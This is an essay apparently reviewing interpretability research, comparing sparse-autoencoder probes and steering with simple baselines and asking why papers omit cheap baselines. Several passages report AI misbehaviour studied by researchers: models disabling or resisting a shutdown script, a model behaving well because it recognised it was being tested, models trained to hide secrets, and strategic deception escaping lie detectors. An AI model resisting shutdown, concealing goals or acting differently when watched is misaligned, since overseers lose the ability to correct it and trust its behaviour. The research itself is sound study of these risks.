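An SAE probe might lose on most tasks and still be worth having for the few where it wins. To allow for this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined someone who trains several kinds of probe for each task and uses whichever does best on validation data. They then measured what this person gains from having SAE probes as well:

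gain = AUC(best of all probes) − AUC(best of the ordinary probes)

"Best" means best on the validation data, while both AUCs are measured on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, the person would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC would have dropped slightly. Adding a method can lower the test AUC because the method may do well on the validation data by luck and be picked over a better one.

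Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. They tried as few as two training texts, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and random flips of up to half the labels. SAE probes might be expected to help more in these conditions, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit noise.

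They also tested eight tasks on unfamiliar kinds of text, where logistic regression usually performed better. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Marks suspected the same weakness in SHIFT, where a latent might represent particular words rather than their meaning.

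Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to SHIFT's second step. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance to the task, then dropped the lower-ranked ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost when applied to that text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 on a task of more practical interest, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

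A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about twenty latents could, and it did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that an SAE's reconstruction of the activations omits the error term ε(x). When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction, AUC fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data. The error term therefore contains information that matters for generalising, which no choice of latents can recover.

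The linear probe scored 0.999 on this task, so an SAE could at best tie it. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their expectation that a few clean latents would capture harmful intent and ignore spurious signals. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and an SAE may represent the spurious signals just as cleanly. A later training method, presented in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), substantially improved SAE probes on unfamiliar data, but probes on the raw activations still did better.

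### Advantages that simple methods then matched

Kantamneni and colleagues did find some apparent successes. In one task, a single latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. But this latent responded mainly to full stops, which revealed a spurious correlation in the dataset. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

They then tried to find the same flaw without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

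Another latent seemed to find errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many sentences that were labelled grammatical but that the latent marked as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. When three large language models were used to label 1,000 sentences by vote, the results differed from 25% of the original labels. Here too, logistic regression found mislabelled sentences.

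The latent clearly beat logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. For example, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a 30-point lead on the mislabelled sentences means a 10-point deficit on the rest. Any classifier that follows the original labels less closely will tend to show this pattern, so the latent's lead is less impressive than it sounds.

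The third case concerns the inputs. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when the probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks. SAE probes now won 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a version that reads the whole text:

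score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ · q) add up to 1

Here xₜ is the activation at token *t*, the learned direction *q* sets each token's weight, and *v* detects the concept. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins had come from using more of the text than the baselines did.

SAEs may still be the more convenient way to find faults in a dataset. Through a latent for question marks, Smith and colleagues noticed that all the questions in their training data were harmless, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They doubt they would have caught this with linear probes unless they had also read through the data. An SAE probe can also show several clues separately, whereas a linear probe merges everything it uses into one direction.

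They removed such clues before training any of the probes, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE's discovery as much as the SAE probe did. One could measure the SAE's contribution by training the linear probe on three datasets: the original data, data cleaned using latents, and data cleaned for the same number of hours using a ranked word list.

### Detecting and steering named concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks. *Concept detection* means recognising whether a passage expresses a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Steering* means making a model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Most of the steering methods add a multiple of some direction to the model's activations.

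The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, so there was supposed to be a latent for every one. A language model judged each steered answer on how well it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read as fluent text (*f*), with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

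3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero.

The table gives averages over both models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | What it receives for each concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
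| LoRA | 72 texts that express the concept | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 144 labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 144 labelled texts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 144 labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent with the published description | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

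In detection, the SAE trailed the mean difference mostly because it used the wrong latent. Choosing the latent with labelled texts closed 90% of the gap, but that only brought the SAE level with a classifier that counts words. The word counts do well partly because a language model wrote the positive examples, and such text has telltale vocabulary. The biographies have the same weakness as a test.

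Labels didn't help the SAE at all in steering. A possible reason is that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best ones to steer with, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found on several tasks. The linear probe also had nearly the best score in detection but one of the worst in steering, so a direction that detects a concept is not necessarily a good one for changing what the model does.

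Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAE's score stayed at about 0.16. But AxBench tests only whether a method can add a concept, and SHIFT removes one.

The mean difference has beaten SAEs at steering elsewhere too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. A mean difference in the raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

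### A reply on behalf of SAEs

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE scores were poor partly because an automated procedure had described the latents poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling latents with the help of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".

For each latent and tag, they predicted that a post has the tag if the latent is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. They dropped latents with little apparent effect on the model's output and tags with too few posts, then kept the fifty best pairs of latent and tag. To steer the model, they fixed the latent's coefficient at a high value.

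On Gemma-2-9B, the tags from several forums gave steering scores close to the AxBench figures for LoRA, which are about 0.6. Prompting still did better overall, but the SAE nearly matched it at including the concept in its answers. In one example, with a latent for alcohol turned up, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave this 2 points for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score, their harmonic mean, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

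This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what SAEs can do. Better descriptions are only part of the explanation. The latents Jørgensen and Hansen had selected still steered better than random ones when they went back to the published descriptions. Some latents are evidently much better for steering than others, and an average over arbitrary latents hides this.

The reply's approach also relies on labels, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they find concepts without them. Anyone with a large collection of tagged posts could use it to compute mean differences or train LoRA instead. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test either on the new tags. Their LoRA figures come from AxBench, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting also improved on the new tags, possibly because the model handles simpler labels better, so LoRA might have improved too.

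Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent, whereas AxBench fixes a concept and tests how well each method produces it. A user who needs a particular concept may therefore find that no latent for it was kept. In AxBench, where labelled texts were available but the concepts were fixed, the SAE's steering score stayed low. This suggests that the choice of concepts explains part of the improvement, although the two studies also used different SAEs and layers.

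Tuning probably explains less than Jørgensen and Hansen's reply implies. They tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using a single strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues report tuning the strength for each concept, choosing among 14 values on five of ten instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values on 20 instructions, which is a more thorough search of the same kind.

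The result may not extend to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs. A fair comparison would fix a list of tags before anyone looks at the latents, then use the same posts for the SAE, the mean difference and LoRA.

### Explaining what a model did

Interpretability may be more useful for explaining a model's behaviour than for detecting a concept that someone has already named. *Would this change your answer?* tests this with thousands of real cases. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

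In the test, a language model reads a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimates whether the edit would change the behaviour. The baseline uses only the conversation. The other versions can also consult one of three tools: descriptions of active SAE latents; an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; or a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes activations in free text.

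None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and changing the predicting model made no difference. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output contained the causal link 0.6% of the time. The test excluded tools that intervene on the model, because trying out an intervention is close to running the experiment being predicted. Its results are therefore not evidence against methods such as SHIFT.

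Simple methods can also complement a compute-intensive interpretability tool, making it more practical by picking where to use it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) examines which tokens an auditor should have explained when looking for a threat such as a hidden malicious instruction. A ranking based only on the structure of the chat usually picked more relevant tokens than signals from the model's computation did. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the tokens was almost as successful as explaining all of them.

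### Where interpretability methods have won

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent win over a controlled baseline. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that each used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation.

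An investigator, also a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. It could also receive one other source of information. The table gives the investigator's accuracy in percent.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
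| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Vote among decision trees (no investigator) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best. Otherwise, the best method was *relevance patching*, a refinement of the gradient method that estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision. SAE latents and circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a model's computation, didn't help. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient methods tracked which facts the rule used, while most of the other tools mainly tracked which facts were in the prompt. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores and at most about 2% in SAE-based scores.

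The last row of the table is a simple baseline in which decision trees that fit the ten decisions vote on each new case. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet it came within 0.2 to 3.1 points of relevance patching. It has an advantage, though, because it correctly assumes that the hidden rule is a decision tree. Relevance patching has a clearer lead at identifying which facts the rule used. With no explanation available, its F1 score for this was 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for the investigator with no extra information.

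Other successes involve models trained to hide something. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracles beat earlier tools that read a model's internals on three tests of this kind, and on two of the three they matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text. That method simply started the model off with a phrase such as "The secret is" and let it continue. In the blind test by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, but made little difference on models trained on example conversations. The best text-based tools still did better.

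In all these cases, training had put something into the model that an investigator couldn't read in the prompt and that the model would not or could not reveal. Such training also tends to leave an obvious trace. A model with a secret word may represent that word when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. But when a model misreads code because of a misleading name, the cause is in the prompt, where a reader might spot it. The biographies are like the code example, because "she" is in the text and a script can delete it.

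Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. Like Peng and colleagues, they see a stronger case for SAEs in discovery, and also when the same latents can help answer many questions.

Even in discovery tasks, an interpretability method's advantage can depend on which baselines it is compared with. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAEs to find differences between the outputs of two models, and found larger differences at a lower cost than two methods that asked a language model to compare the outputs. Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE-based method with a new language-model baseline on the same kind of task and found the baseline competitive.

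## Why cheap baselines were often left out, and whether that can be defended

Deleting gendered words was an obvious baseline to try on the biographies, since De-Arteaga and colleagues had done it in the paper that introduced the dataset. Yet Marks and colleagues left it out of the SHIFT paper, and Yin and colleagues left it out of theirs two years later. Several researchers have since explained why they neglected simple baselines in their own work, and their accounts are better evidence than critics' guesses about other people's motives.

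Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers omit simple baselines. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used a language model to answer twenty questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, 17% as proposing a new evaluation metric and 11% as including a user study. These percentages are rough, since the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with only 22. The survey's main findings don't include how many papers tried a simple alternative.

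Researchers reviewing the field have complained about missing comparisons. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many papers lack rigorous comparisons with other approaches. In another paper, Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's faults, along with cherry-picked examples and incompatible metrics. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) criticize the lack of sanity checks, such as running a method on a random model, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Fazl Barez co-wrote all three papers, so these criticisms are not independent.

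Sanity checks of this kind test a method's mechanism, as do the tests against explicit nulls (results from cases where there is nothing to find) that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. A field could adopt all of them and still not know whether a short script would reduce bias as well as the method does.

### Scores that cheap methods could not enter

SAE researchers could conveniently measure progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active latents. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team says it now thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on useful tasks instead of relying on this measure. Its researchers could lower the reconstruction error but couldn't tell what a lower error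 would let them do. Neel Nanda said in a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

Reconstruction scores exclude most simple baselines, because a word list or a linear probe doesn't reconstruct activations and so has no score. These scores were also a poor guide to usefulness. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a retrospective by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues on their study of 113 tasks, reports that newer SAE designs had better reconstruction scores but didn't improve probing by a statistically significant amount.

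This explanation is the best supported, because it comes from people describing their own work. It doesn't fit SHIFT, though, which Marks and colleagues tested on a practical task from the start.

### Demonstrations that were not supposed to win everything

In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks writes that concept bottleneck probing was the only reasonable baseline he and his colleagues could think of that met the task's conditions. He learned about word deletion only later.

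Marks also thinks that winning a "fair fight", in which every method works under the same restrictions, gives most of the evidence that an insight is real, even if the problem is a toy one. He says SHIFT would certainly lose a "no holds barred" contest, in which a rival may do whatever solves the problem, such as generating synthetic data to isolate gender.

This is a good reason to leave out synthetic data, but not word deletion, which needs no balanced data and therefore belongs in a fair comparison. Marks says the paper lacked that baseline because nobody on the team thought of it, not because the demonstration was modest.

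### No benchmark that required a comparison

In most of machine learning, a new method must show gains on established benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability had no such requirement, so a paper could be accepted for novelty alone, while reviewers might dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. They also criticise the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve".

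They offer little direct evidence about reviewers. Their closest figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Those reviewers objected to findings that lead to no action, which is a different fault from leaving out a simpler baseline.

Interpretability research emphasized understanding over use before these benchmarks existed. In 2023, Stephen Casper said on the podcast AXRP that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that more work on engineering applications would give better signals of progress. AxBench and SAEBench appeared only in 2025, after the SHIFT paper. But a benchmark includes only the baselines its designers think of, and SAEBench's automated version of SHIFT has no word-deletion baseline either.

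### More effort for the favoured method

Researchers may tune their own method harder than the methods they compare it with, but nobody seems to have measured this in interpretability. The closest evidence is again *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, where Kantamneni and colleagues write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results kept disappearing once they worked harder on the baselines.

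SAE probes at first seemed to help on very noisy datasets, but the researchers had taken the highest test score among all the probes, which no real user could do. When they chose the probe by its validation score, the benefit disappeared.

Nanda also suggested looking for spurious correlations with ordinary logistic regression, and they were surprised that it worked. A team that stopped at the first encouraging result could have published, in good faith, a claim that SAEs did better.

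Uneven treatment can also favour the baseline. A commenter on the retrospective pointed out that the study used the same layer for every task, the one where the ordinary methods did best on average. Someone replied, agreeing that this favoured those methods somewhat, but expected it to make little difference.

Tuning is not a good explanation for SHIFT. Marks and colleagues tuned concept bottleneck probing, and poor tuning can't have affected the baselines they didn't run.

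### The habit of looking inside the model

The SHIFT paper's comparisons used random latents, neurons and keyword directions, which all work with activations. Word deletion, by contrast, changes the text before it reaches the model. People who specialise in a model's internals may look for alternatives only there.

Habit may explain why researchers left out simple baselines. This is partly conjecture, but Google DeepMind's team gives it some first-hand support by describing a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks may be another example. They tested instructions in the prompt but not the removal of names, in the same year that Marks was urging others to look for the best existing baseline. For SHIFT, habit seems the most likely explanation, since it would explain why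 a team that did look for baselines missed one already in the literature.

### The case for trying the simplest method first

Google DeepMind's team wants to help advanced AI go well, but it can't yet test its methods on the systems it worries about. It therefore uses *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real aim. Its rule for these tasks is to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to add complexity only when these fail. A new method is worth developing once someone has tried the standard ones and worked out what is wrong with them.

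In one of the team's examples, a model solving maths problems in a computer terminal learns that it will be shut down before it finishes, and it sometimes disables the shutdown script. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied, so they investigated no further. This explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

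The simplest adequate method can be one that works on a model's internals. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers there subtracted a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

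The strongest argument for the rule is that it helps researchers choose better problems as well as better methods. If Marks and colleagues had begun with word deletion, they would have found out how easy the biographies were before inspecting any latents. They could then have looked for a dataset where deletion failed.

### Understanding as a goal in itself

Bau (2025) replied to the pragmatic vision the following week with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which argues that some research needs no practical justification. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky in 1609, but he saw the moons of Jupiter and changed how people understood the universe. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people a second example of intelligence that they can take apart and inspect.

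His example also supports the other side. Galileo had already used his telescope to show the Venetian Senate ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours. That demonstration compared the telescope with the simplest possible baseline, unaided sight.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at OpenAI, gives a more practical reason to seek full understanding. Someone who knows why a safety technique works can better predict when it will stop working, especially in future systems that differ from current ones. The post proposes measuring progress by interpretability's own standards. In one test, the experimenter writes an explanation of when each feature is active, replaces the real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and checks whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests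 of this sort, which leaves plenty of room for progress. A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because no human could hold in mind all the detail in a large model.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries about what happens when a field pursues both understanding and useful intervention, which he compares to two scoreboards. If people recognise only better task scores as progress, the research that survives will be whatever beat the baselines, even if it explained nothing. The worry is realistic, since Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research largely because of results on practical tasks.

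The best reply is that a claim of understanding also needs a test it could fail, though the test need not be a comparison with a simple baseline. Google DeepMind treats baselines as crucial when a project contributes a method, but mainly asks for a nontrivial prediction that comes true when a project contributes understanding. Interpretability's usual metrics are not enough on their own, because SAEs with partly random components score well on them.

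SHIFT passes this kind of test regardless of how well word deletion performs, because ablating the latents judged to be about gender made the classifier rely less on gender.

### Young methods against established ones

New methods often lose to older ones that many people have refined, and researchers who abandoned every method that lost early would miss some that needed more time. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that many scientific advances took years to produce results. Lan and colleagues, who now want common standards, still think a free-form start was good for the field. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world.

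A good tool can also lose to a baseline because the test doesn't suit it. Another commenter on the SAE probing retrospective imagined a perfect SAE with one latent for every feature in the model. A probe limited to 16 of those latents could still do worse than an ordinary probe on a task that depends on 50 features, because the ordinary probe can combine any number of weak clues. Marks argues in a follow-up post, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, that standard machine learning is the better choice for any problem people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. A loss on such a problem is weak evidence about how interpretability would do on other problems.

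However, even if a method loses to a baseline because it is immature, that is no reason to leave out the result. A published loss gives later versions a score to beat, and if immaturity is the cause, the gap should shrink as the method improves. For SAE probes, newer designs have so far brought no clear improvement. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that methods also came before theory in deep learning, but researchers could tell from measurable gains which ideas to keep. They think explainability lacks such a signal.

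The argument that it is unfair to compare a new method with mature baselines is also weaker for some baselines than others. It applies better to linear probes, which have been refined over a long time, than to deleting "he" and "she", which has had no such refinement.

### When the task drifts away from the aim

A proxy task can stop being a good proxy once researchers start optimising for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Similarly, researchers who tuned SAEs to beat word deletion on the biographies would be selecting for good latents for pronouns and names, which don't help stop a reward model from favouring flattery.

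Optimising too early can also prevent a discovery. In one project, supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, researchers spent a month or two exploring how a model represents its assistant persona, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that they could test in practical ways, such as by checking whether strengthening it makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task. Lindsey uses such tasks mainly as a final check.

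But researchers can guard against drift by using several tasks and holding some back, so drift doesn't justify doing without tasks. Measures internal to interpretability drift too, as reconstruction error did. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from the aim, but offers no rule for recognising when it has. A held-back task would help with this. If changes to SHIFT raised its score on the biographies but not on a second dataset with a subtler signal, the researchers would know they were only getting better at removing pronouns.

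### What a proof-of-concept paper owes its readers

These arguments support publishing a method that loses to a simple baseline, but not leaving the baseline out. A proof-of-concept paper should make clear whether it claims that the method works as described or that people should use it. If it claims only that the method works as described, tying with word deletion is not a failure.

Even then, the authors should run the simplest method that obeys the rules of the task, because readers need its result to judge how hard the task is. They can look for such a method in the paper that introduced the dataset, or ask someone outside interpretability how they would solve the problem. Either approach would probably have led them to word deletion.

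Sometimes an experiment's rules exclude a simple method, and the authors should then explain why a real user would face the same restriction. Google DeepMind describes a project in which an unwanted cue appears in all of the training data, much as in the biased set, and the method must stop a model from learning the cue while leaving the data unchanged. That rule excludes deleting words. It is reasonable if the cue is a hint that the model is in training, since such a hint may be impossible to remove from realistic data, but it would be hard to justify if the cue were a pronoun.

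The authors should also report how many settings they tried for each method and how they chose among them. If they expect their method to beat the baselines on a harder task, they should describe that task precisely enough for others to test the prediction.

For SHIFT, most of this would have required one more table row and a paragraph of explanation. SHIFT would have won the comparison at the layer Marks and colleagues used, and readers would have known from the start that a few lines of code could achieve almost four fifths of its improvement.
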